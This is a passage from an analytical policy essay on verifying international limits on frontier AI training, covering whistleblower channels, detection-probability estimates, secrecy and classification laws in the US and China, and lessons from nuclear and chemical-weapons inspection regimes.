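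Some RAND researchers see hardening as the remedy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The invented numbers support their view for the end of the hardening process, when sabotage works only a quarter of the time and a state must be more than 80 per cent sure of the threat for an attack to be worthwhile. But on the same numbers, an attack could be very tempting shortly before that point, and resilience alone would not let either government know whether the other was about to dominate it.

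The most dangerous step is therefore to harden leaky labs without monitoring them, especially if only one side does it. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative would have the United States take this step. Labs may be ready for SL5 before the monitoring equipment is, but states could start some monitoring earlier. Chip registries and visits by human inspectors need little new technology, and a government could offer both before its labs cut their outside connections. It could also announce the labs' building work in advance, so that a rival does not discover it by satellite and have to guess at its purpose.

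## Can lab staff report violations when they are bound to secrecy?

Even a lab that has cut its outside connections employs people who know what it is doing. If they could lawfully report a breach to a verifier, the verifier would get evidence that satellites and power meters cannot provide, without having to recruit a spy. Insiders are especially useful for detecting research that needs little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, but the people using such a cluster would know about it.

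Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think states could have one running within a year. But lab staff have usually promised secrecy to their employer, and sometimes to their government.

### From a suspicion to an inspection

A treaty would have to settle who may report and to whom. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), protects employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials who report credible information about a violation in good faith, either to the treaty's institutions or to any member state. It voids contracts that forbid such reports, offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treats retaliation as a violation of the treaty.

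Baker and colleagues consider how an employee could talk to the verifier under a government that wants to stop her. Encrypted messages are not enough, because they don't protect someone whom the state is filming or whose computer it has tampered with. Baker and colleagues suggest meeting in person, roughly as follows:

1. *The lab regularly sends staff to a building that the verifier guards.* Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the lab cannot tell who reported something.
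2. *Each employee checks what the lab has declared about her work.* She reads the declarations on a computer that the lab has loaded. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen. The verifier takes only a hash, to confirm that the lab has made the same declarations elsewhere.
3. *The employee answers questions that both sides have agreed.* She may describe a suspected violation in outline and say where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code.
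4. *The verifier investigates.* She can ask the lab for an explanation, examine the suspicious site more closely or, in an extreme case, demand that the lab switch off its chips in the meantime.

An employee who checks her lab's declarations can expose a breach without knowing it is one. If the lab has declared her training run as customer service work, she can report the mismatch without knowing what the treaty forbids. The agreed questions also protect the lab, because employees can tell it if the verifier presses them for trade secrets.

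A tip can also reduce the number of random checks needed on a lab's records from thousands to a handful. If an employee names the cluster and the day, and half the records from that day are false, five checks in the guarded room have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

The lab might send only loyal staff, or impostors. Baker and colleagues propose checking the visitors against publications and social media, and testing whether they know what their jobs require. Each impostor could also report the deception. At a company like the chip maker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, it would be impractical for everyone to visit, so the verifier would mainly see the most relevant staff.

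The number of people who could report a violation depends on its type. This table condenses a longer list by Baker and colleagues.

| Violation | People who could know |
|---|---|
| False declaration of a run | Researchers on the project; officials who ordered it; engineers who deceived the monitors |
| Undeclared work at a known site | All of these, and the managers of the cluster |
| Hidden data centre | All of these, and builders, guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff |

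A hidden data centre involves the widest range of people. Many of them would know only that the building exists, but that is enough to report a violation if the state had to declare it.

### How many people have to know?

The formula for random checks also works for people. If *N* people know about a violation and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

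1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If each informed person has a 0.5 per cent chance (q) of revealing a violation, the chance of detection is 92 per cent when 500 people know about it, but only 14 per cent when 30 do. For comparison, the table includes two real teams, with sizes taken from MIRI's draft and from Baker and colleagues.

| People who know | q = 0.1% | q = 0.5% | q = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (a small covert team) | 3% | 14% | 45% |
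| 199 (authors of the DeepSeek-V3 paper) | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 500 (a large project) | 39% | 92% | Practically certain |
| 1,254 (contributors to Google's Gemini) | 71% | 99.8% | Practically certain |

Nobody has measured *q*. Under 0.1 per cent of Manhattan Project staff spied on it, but a lawful channel should attract a larger share. How much larger is unclear. Deterrence may not require a large team. If *q* is 0.5 per cent, 45 informed people are enough to push the chance of detection past 20 per cent, the point at which cheating was no longer worthwhile in the hypothetical inspection example.

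A state can respond by telling fewer people what the project is for. If it employs 500 people but only 30 know, the chance of detection falls from 92 to 14 per cent, and each of the 30 would have to be 16 times as likely to report to restore it. The other 470 can still help if they are able to check declarations. If each has a 0.05 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a mismatch, the overall chance of detection rises to 32 per cent.

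Automation could reduce the number of people who know about a violation, even without deliberate secrecy. Baker and colleagues expect some managers, builders and maintenance staff to remain even if AI does all the engineering. They also suggest that states could require labs to train their AI engineering systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could have this training removed, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

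The assumption that people decide independently is doubtful, because colleagues share managers, fears and beliefs, and a government will staff a covert project with people it trusts. Suppose that in half of all covert projects control is so tight that nobody would report, while in the other half each person has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The average chance per person is still 0.5 per cent, but with 500 people the chance of detection falls from 92 to 50 per cent, and adding more people cannot raise it further. With 30 people it falls only from 14 to 13 per cent. The formula therefore overstates the chance of detection mainly for large teams.

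Reports may also come too late to stop a violation. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date known, it typically lasted about three years, so a report within a year could still stop it, but a ninety-day training run might be over by then.

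### Why interviews catch different people

Interviews can expose a violation by accident, even when no one is willing to report it. An accomplice who would never blow the whistle can normally keep quiet, but in an interview she has to lie, and her lies have to match everyone else's. If each of 30 accomplices had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of giving something away, the chance that at least one would do so is 79 per cent, compared with 14 per cent when the verifier waits for a volunteer.

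The verifier has to interview the right 30 people, though, and a state would leave the staff of a secret site off its lists. The verifier could look for them by profession. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so a verifier might be able to approach most of those capable of defeating a chip's defences. The pool of frontier AI researchers is larger, and Scher puts it in the thousands or tens of thousands.

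The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Scher and Thiergart propose holding it in a neutral place and guaranteeing the interviewee's safety. An official in the room would protect secrets but also frighten the interviewee, so Baker and colleagues' arrangement, in which the supervisor cannot see the screen, seems a better compromise. Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. If any of them lied, investigators could later hold the false statement against them.

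Scher disagrees with Baker and colleagues about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher would fund the research and treat even a weak signal as a reason to investigate further, though he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing the technology because governments could abuse it. Their caution is justified here, since a government could use a reliable lie detector to identify employees who had spoken to the verifier.

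### Contracts and fear

Labs use two kinds of contract terms to keep staff quiet. Confidentiality terms forbid them to disclose facts, and non-disparagement terms forbid them to criticise the company. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms or risk losing shares they had already earned. After a public outcry, the company dropped these terms and released most former employees from them, but not from confidentiality, which is the greater obstacle to reporting a treaty violation. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to the authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that such agreements, which AI companies allegedly still use, deter current and former staff from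 approaching the federal government.

Fear of retaliation may keep more people from reporting violations than secrecy agreements do. Beri and Baker drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. Between 43 and 57 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered harm to their careers, and four received death threats. At least 90 per cent were insiders, and at least 87 per cent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons.

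Estimating *q* requires knowing how many people kept silent, but the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known. Only 13 per cent of them sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. About three-quarters of the cases were in the United States, so the sample also offers little evidence about Chinese labs.

Beri and Baker recommend legal protection, anonymous channels, and advice for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They also recommend a reward of 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting fine, the same share the SEC pays. Money played a part in 27 per cent of their cases, although rewards were rarely available. A treaty body, however, may have no fines from which to pay a reward. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1961 that a government accused of breaking a disarmament treaty should pay the informant $1 million tax-free,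 to be returned if the information proved false. MIRI's draft offers no payment, because governments might see it as a bribe to betray one's country.

### Who may lawfully hear a report?

Existing laws protect some reports by lab staff, but none of the laws described here protects reports to a rival government or a treaty body. The most specific is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It forbids frontier model developers to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or people inside the company who can deal with the problem. California officials may pass a report to the federal government after considering trade secrets and national security. The federal government could then forward it to a treaty body, but this route doesn't help when the United States is the party breaking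 the treaty.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds other gaps. Contractors have no protection, though labs often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. Only staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents may report a danger that breaks no law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although a whistleblower can also sue. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

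SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, so it would not cover every training run above a treaty's cap. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which might include a secret project. However, California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report any breach of the law to a government agency. If Congress made treaty violations illegal, an employee of a Californian lab could report one to American authorities with some protection under existing state law.

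The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no progress since the bill's referral to a Senate committee in May 2025, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. Senator Grassley's office says it would protect disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. Existing federal law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree so much about the risks.

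The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the act. According to LawAI, those rules, unlike SB 53, also protect whistleblowers' family members. Staff may report to national authorities or EU bodies, but national laws on classified information still apply. In China, Article 111 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to supply state secrets or intelligence unlawfully to an organisation abroad, with sentences of up to life imprisonment in the most serious cases. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret cluster to a foreign inspector would be at grave risk unless China changed that law or exempted reports under the treaty.

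Treaty drafters have recognised that informants need protection. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would oblige states to protect people who report violations to the state or "a trusted international entity". MIRI notes in its draft that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's inspection system protects informants from their own governments.

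### Vanunu, Mirzayanov and the duty to report

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs and details of its weapons work to *The Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the work he exposed did not breach it, and no inspectorate had the power to act.

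Governments can take decades to act on a true report. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet and then Russian chemical weapons programme, revealed in 1992 that the programme had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. States were then completing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia jailed him and charged him with disclosing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994. The convention's members did not add the agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

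Both men went to newspapers because they had no lawful channel. In *Societal Verification*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993), who had left the Manhattan Project, proposed creating one. A treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would give every citizen the right and duty to report violations to an international authority, and would oblige each state to write this into its own law. Scientists would also keep registers of their colleagues and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. The idea dated from the 1950s. One of its first advocates, Lewis Bohn, wanted to make it a crime to conceal a violation from the inspectors, and to require governments to publicise that law.

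Rotblat cites a 1958 poll in six democracies, in which at least half of those asked in each country said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would, compared with 69 per cent of others. If even a tenth of those willing scientists and engineers actually reported, the chance of any one team member reporting (q) would be over 8 per cent, and a team of 30 would have about a 93 per cent chance of being exposed. But people can tell a pollster they would report much more easily than they can risk prison by doing it.

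The US State Department later revived the idea in a speech, *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which said that the information revolution had brought it "closer to reality". Bansak (2012) imagined citizens helping to monitor a nuclear test ban with an earthquake-detecting app on their phones. The public could help less in verifying AI agreements, because neighbours may notice new power lines and generators but a phone cannot detect what a chip is computing.

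### Open and closed societies

A treaty could give both sides the same reporting channel but very different assurance that the other is complying. Suppose 500 people know of a violation in each country, and q, the chance that any one of them reports it, is 0.5 per cent in the open society but 0.05 per cent in the closed one. The closed society's government then has a 92 per cent chance of learning about its rival's violation, while the open society's government has only a 22 per cent chance. About 5,000 people in the closed society would have to know of the violation for the two chances to be equal.

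Rotblat thought that citizen reporting could work even in a dictatorship, because a state would have to admit monitoring offices to join the treaty, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But he assumed that the treaty would be made in an atmosphere of trust, which is least likely between the rivals who most need verification. Informants are not necessarily safe in democracies either, as Vanunu's prison sentence shows. Asylum helps those who can leave, but a state could withhold passports or keep relatives at home. The open society would do better to treat reports as a supplement and insist on more inspections, chip checks and compulsory visits by staff in both countries.

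Two provisions in MIRI's draft would make the asymmetry worse. The first requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, although the draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities. Taken literally, this means a Chinese engineer's report would go to the Chinese government. The second requires a council to approve challenge inspections unanimously. The council initially consists of those two governments, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though Scher notes that no member has yet requested one. An AI treaty should let a whistleblower's report trigger an inspection without the accused government's consent, and let the technical body withhold anything that would identify the whistleblower.

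### False reports and a narrow exception

A channel that makes reporting easy also makes it easy to file false reports. Rotblat feared that a government planning to cheat might flood the channel with false alarms to discredit it. A rival could also plant reports to send inspectors to sites it wants to see. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If the technical body received 100 reports about one country, of which 2 were true, and picked 20 at random to inspect, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of picking at least one true report. If it could first reject 80 of the false ones, it could inspect all the rest.

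Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports and punished deliberate lies, whereas Beri and Baker want anonymity because fear deters people from reporting. Meeting informants in the verifier's building can satisfy both, since the verifier learns who they are but the lab does not. The verifier can then check that they worked where they claim and look for a second source. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only after independent confirmation, which removes most of the profit from inventing a violation.

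The exception to secrecy can be narrow. American law has one for trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. A treaty could extend this exception to state secrets and to reports made to its own technical body. It would cover the location of undeclared chips, the size and dates of a forbidden training run, and false declarations, but not weights, code or descriptions of methods. An employee who disclosed information to a newspaper or a competitor would lose the exception's protection.

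An employee cannot always tell whether she has seen a violation, so the exception should also protect honest mistakes. SB 53 protects staff who have "reasonable cause to believe" that they are reporting a danger or a breach, a standard that LawAI considers favourable to whistleblowers. A treaty could adopt the same standard and let staff ask the verifier for confidential advice before they report.

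A treaty that limits compute would require governments to declare their clusters, so a report of an undeclared cluster would reveal only what the state had already promised to disclose, even though governments may object that its location is a military secret. A government could still punish the informant under another pretext. But if the treaty banned retaliation, the arrest of a known informant might give other states clearer evidence of a breach than they had of the hidden training run.

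## What changes if governments classify frontier AI?

Most of what frontier labs hide today is commercial information, which a company can choose to show to an inspector. Once a government classifies that information, showing it to a foreigner becomes a crime unless the government authorises it. Classification doesn't always prevent inspection, since states have inspected classified items before, including parts of nuclear weapons. How much it harms verification depends on what the government classifies.

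### How American AI could become classified

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows an official to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if its release could be expected to damage national security. A training method that a lab develops with its own money falls outside this rule, but a government contract can bring a lab's work under it. A lab that works on a classified contract has to clear its staff, get its buildings approved and follow a guide that specifies which information is classified. In May 2026 the Pentagon said that seven AI companies had agreed to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Such an agreement makes the work on those networks secret, but not the commercial model. If a lab trained a model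 further on classified documents, though, the government would probably treat the new weights as classified, since the model might reproduce text from them.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers inventions the government had no part in. If a defence agency objects to the publication of a patent application, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. These orders would cover little of frontier AI, because a lab that wants to keep a method secret doesn't apply for a patent on it.

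Congress could go further by passing a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used that rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used only public sources. The ban lasted about six months, until the government dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce, since thousands of researchers already know the basic methods and many have published them.

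Arnold, writing about military-grade security, proposes a new classification system that would treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. He would identify these models by traits such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning. Staff would need clearances, and the government would audit the data centres. He would leave low-risk models alone and require safety tests for those in between, with secrecy only for sensitive parts such as the weights. This is a sensible way to limit the burden on industry, but the models he would make state secrets are the ones an international agreement would most need to cover.

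A government can also deny foreigners access to information without classifying it. American export controls can treat showing technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended these controls to the unpublished weights of models trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP, then announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. A similar rule could require a licence to show a Chinese inspector material that an American with building access might see without one.

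### China's rules on state secrets

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. It binds officials, companies and citizens. It has three grades of secret, which can normally stay classified for up to 10, 20 or 30 years. People with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and face restrictions for a time after they leave the job.

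China's state secrets law applies to a private AI lab in two main ways. The lab may take on secret work for the state, much as an American contractor does, or an authority may decide that something the lab made concerns national security. If it is unclear whether something is a state secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. A Chinese lab therefore can't always know in advance what it may show an inspector, whereas an American lab with no government contracts usually can.

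China's Data Security Law of 2021 adds another obstacle. It forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, and it restricts exports of data that the authorities consider important. A treaty inspectorate may not count as either, but few companies would want to risk breaking the law. An agreement would have to explicitly exempt inspections from these rules.

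### What governments had restricted by December 2026

The main American step is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but President Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement, saying he disliked parts of it, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

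The order makes the government's test secret but does not classify the labs' models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that there is a good reason for this secrecy, because an adversary who knew the test could work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress, and that some of a model's own developers may not learn how it scored if they lack clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role in both setting and applying the standard. It proposes that research centres with cleared staff, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments.

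The White House has since kept the rules around the test secret too. It finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By early November, it had declined to give key documents to a non-profit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

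The government's civilian AI testers have also become less open about their work. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI supported testing in classified environments. The White House had the announcement taken down, and in June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to a news aggregator's summary, HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the centre, since renamed, reports informally to the White House and is still not publishing. The summary attributes this to a lack of leadership as well as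 the change in oversight.

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Force coordinates policy and will not do AI research, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. Its charter also covers how companies report breaches and hacks to the government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

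These measures put intelligence officials in charge of questions that a civilian agency used to answer partly in public, though none of them classifies a commercial lab's weights, methods or data centres. That could soon affect diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department helped design the framework, expects to exchange best practices for testing with China, but he could not share a classified benchmark without special permission. An agreement that required tests would therefore need a second benchmark that both sides could read.

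### What a verifier would lose

If the United States classified a frontier project, foreign inspectors would lose access first. Even with an escort, they could not enter a room where secret material was visible, because the law forbids disclosing it to anyone without clearance. Domestic outsiders would also need clearances, so a contract with a lab would no longer be enough to let METR's staff question it about its internal models. Each classified project would have fewer people able to report a violation.

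Allies would probably lose access too. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many American models before release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new ones. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. If an ally's testers depend on companies choosing to submit their models, a rival's inspectors would need a much stronger right of access.

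Observation from outside would suffer less, because classifying a site does not hide its heat. But analysts use building permits, electricity contracts and company announcements to interpret satellite images, and all of these could disappear from public view for a classified site. Mistakes like Epoch AI's in Wisconsin would become more likely.

Shared monitoring devices would meet the most resistance. If a lab's weights were classified, security officers would have to approve the rival's computer in Cankaya's guarded room, and they might refuse to let it leave the building. They might also classify the hashes that the taps send out, because a hash confirms whether a stolen file is genuine. Someone would have to rule in advance that hashes and verdicts are unclassified.

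A government might ask to exempt its classified clusters altogether. Even a small exemption would undermine a strict cap. At the speed used in earlier examples, 5,000 exempt chips could perform

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second,

and would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days. They would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁷. An agreement with the highest cap could therefore tolerate a small military exemption if inspectors could confirm the number of chips.

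### What a government could offer in return

Classification would also mean that the government signing an agreement, rather than a company, gives up the secrets. A government that controls a project can order it to comply, answer for it and decide what to release, without fearing that the lab will sue or lobby against the inspection.

When the US Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it had to protect private companies from unreasonable searches, so inspectors need a warrant if a plant's owner refuses them entry. They would not need one at a military laboratory, because senior officials could order it to admit them.

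A government can also share secrets selectively. The United States and Russia gave each other details about their nuclear forces that they did not make public. An AI treaty could likewise let American officials tell their Chinese counterparts how much computing each classified run used without making the figures public. Moving a dozen labs' frontier work into one national project would also give the verifier fewer sites to check and one party to hold responsible.

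But the same control makes cheating easier. A government hiding a training run can use its laws against anyone who reveals it, whereas a company would have to deceive its own government. Rivals would also see a national project as a bid for dominance. Classification therefore helps verification only if the government has already promised to disclose certain facts and gives inspectors a way to check them.

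### How inspectors have checked what they could not see

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries had surplus plutonium from dismantled weapons, often still in secret shapes. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that the plutonium came from weapons and would not be used in them again, without letting inspectors learn how to build a bomb.

Their solution was an *information barrier*, a measuring instrument in an enclosure that hides its readings and shows only a light. Detectors recorded the gamma rays and neutrons coming from a closed container. A computer then checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of weapons quality, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The light turned green if all three were true. The equipment was meant to shut down and erase its data if someone opened it.

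American scientists demonstrated a related system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 with prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but neither country placed any material under inspection. A Russian laboratory demonstrated its version in 2009. The initiative failed mainly for political reasons, since no treaty obliged either government to proceed. But the inspectors also never fully worked out how to trust a device they could not open after it had measured something secret.

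Another weakness is that a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium can have the same three properties as a part from a warhead. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed comparing each item with a warhead known to be genuine. The host fires neutrons through the item at a set of detectors that count how many get through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count:

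starting count = N − count expected from a genuine warhead

final count = starting count + count from the item being tested

A genuine warhead brings every detector to about N, which both sides already know, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. Suppose N is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host preloads that detector with a count of 700. If someone has removed some of the plutonium and 500 neutrons get through, the detector ends at 1,200. Random variation is only about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 200 shows that the warhead is a fake.

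The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, it has to prepare two sets, and the inspector decides which to use on the item and which on the trusted warhead. A host that adjusts one set for a fake has at best an even chance that the inspector will use it where the host wants. Over five rounds with new sets, the chance of escaping falls to about 3 per cent:

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

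The inspector still has to find a warhead she trusts, perhaps by choosing one at random from a deployed missile. By 2016, members of the group had tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes. No state is known to have used it on a warhead.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a less technical approach called *managed access*. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present, and let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which they choose at random. If it keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing forbidden is there. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty with much more open inspections, but it took states until 1993 to agree on the weaker rule. Since the convention came into force in 1997,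 inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but nobody has tested managed access in a real challenge inspection.

Inspectors have also dealt with a secret industrial process. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations are commercially valuable and classified, and a plant can be rearranged to make uranium for bombs. Between 1980 and 1983, the countries with this technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year at about two hours' notice. Inspectors look mainly for changes in the pipework that could show the plant was making bomb-grade uranium, which they can do without learning how a centrifuge works.

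New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, relied mostly on counting. Each side gave the other data on its missiles, bombers and bases twice a year, and reported changes in between. Each missile had its own identification number. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. On some visits, they chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were under covers that hid their shape. If the host said a covered object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. Negotiators finished the treaty in about a year because they could build on one from 1991.

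| Arrangement | What stayed hidden | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative | Everything about the plutonium except three yes-or-no answers | 6 years | Demonstrations only |
| Comparison with a trusted warhead | Everything except whether the two match | 2 years from proposal to laboratory test | Laboratory experiments |
| Centrifuge plants | How the centrifuges work | 3 years of talks | Routine use |
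| Managed access | Whatever the host covers | 9 years to signature, 4 more to take effect | Routine visits work; no challenge inspection yet |
| New START | Design of missiles and warheads | 1 year of talks, 10 months to take effect | Inspections from 2011 until the pandemic in 2020 |

New START inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The arrangements in the table that reached regular use count objects or look for a few visible signs, while those that measure the inside of a secret object have not been used outside the laboratory. This is only modest evidence against measuring secret objects, because no treaty has required inspectors to confirm that an individual warhead is genuine.

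### A warhead and a training run

An inspector can count the warheads on a missile in one visit, but a compute cap limits a total that builds up over months. She learns little from a single visit to a cluster about whether the lab has kept to the cap, so she needs records, or equipment that stays in place between visits.

A centrifuge plant is a better comparison, because it also runs a secret process that could serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. But the plant's owner has to move pipes to switch between the two, while a lab can switch a cluster from serving customers to training by loading different software. A visitor would see the same racks and cables either way.

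Plutonium also gives off radiation that its owner can block but would find very hard to imitate. Software has no such signature. Power use comes closest, but Kimpson and colleagues tested disguises that show an operator can alter it, with some penalty. Managed access would also work poorly for AI, for a similar reason. A host may keep challenge inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Traces of a banned chemical may survive that long, but a lab could wipe its disks in an afternoon, so inspectors would need hashes collected before they arrived.

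Those hashes give AI verification one advantage over warhead inspection. An auditor can check a lab's old files against their hashes, then rerun part of the work to see whether it produces the same result. Warhead inspectors have no check as strong as this, because nobody can re-create the state a warhead was in a year ago.

A leak would do harm faster with AI, because someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, while someone who learns a warhead's design still needs plutonium, a factory and years of work. Both superpowers also had good warheads already, so each had less to gain from the other's designs. An AI information barrier would therefore have to leak less than the nuclear ones, while protecting a much more complicated machine.

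Verification equipment would also have to work with new generations of chips. The Trilateral Initiative spent six years on instruments for measuring a metal that does not change. If a cluster's chips last four years, a device designed around one chip could be obsolete before both governments approved it. This favours taps on standard network cables and meters on power lines, which could stay in place when the lab replaced its chips.

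Finally, unlike warheads, AI models are commercial products. A government could not let the public use a classified model, so it would probably classify a lab's newest internal models and its methods while the company kept selling older models. A verifier would then encounter state secrets and trade secrets in the same building, perhaps on the same chips. This combination is manageable at centrifuge plants, but their owners make a single product and rarely change how they make it.

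### Rules to settle before classification

A government can decide how secret a project will be before it knows whether it wants a treaty. Several choices that would take little effort now would be hard to reverse.

1. *Leave the basic quantities unclassified.* These are the location and power supply of each large site, the number of chips and the total computing used for each large run. A cap depends on them, and none of them reveals a training method. If a government insists on hiding a site from the public, it can still agree to tell the other parties.
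2. *Write the power to share into the law.* In 1994 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could exchange some secret weapon data to verify dismantlement. It still needed an agreement with Russia, and talks on one broke off in 1995. A new AI statute could include the power from the start, and state that hashes and pass-or-fail verdicts are not secret.
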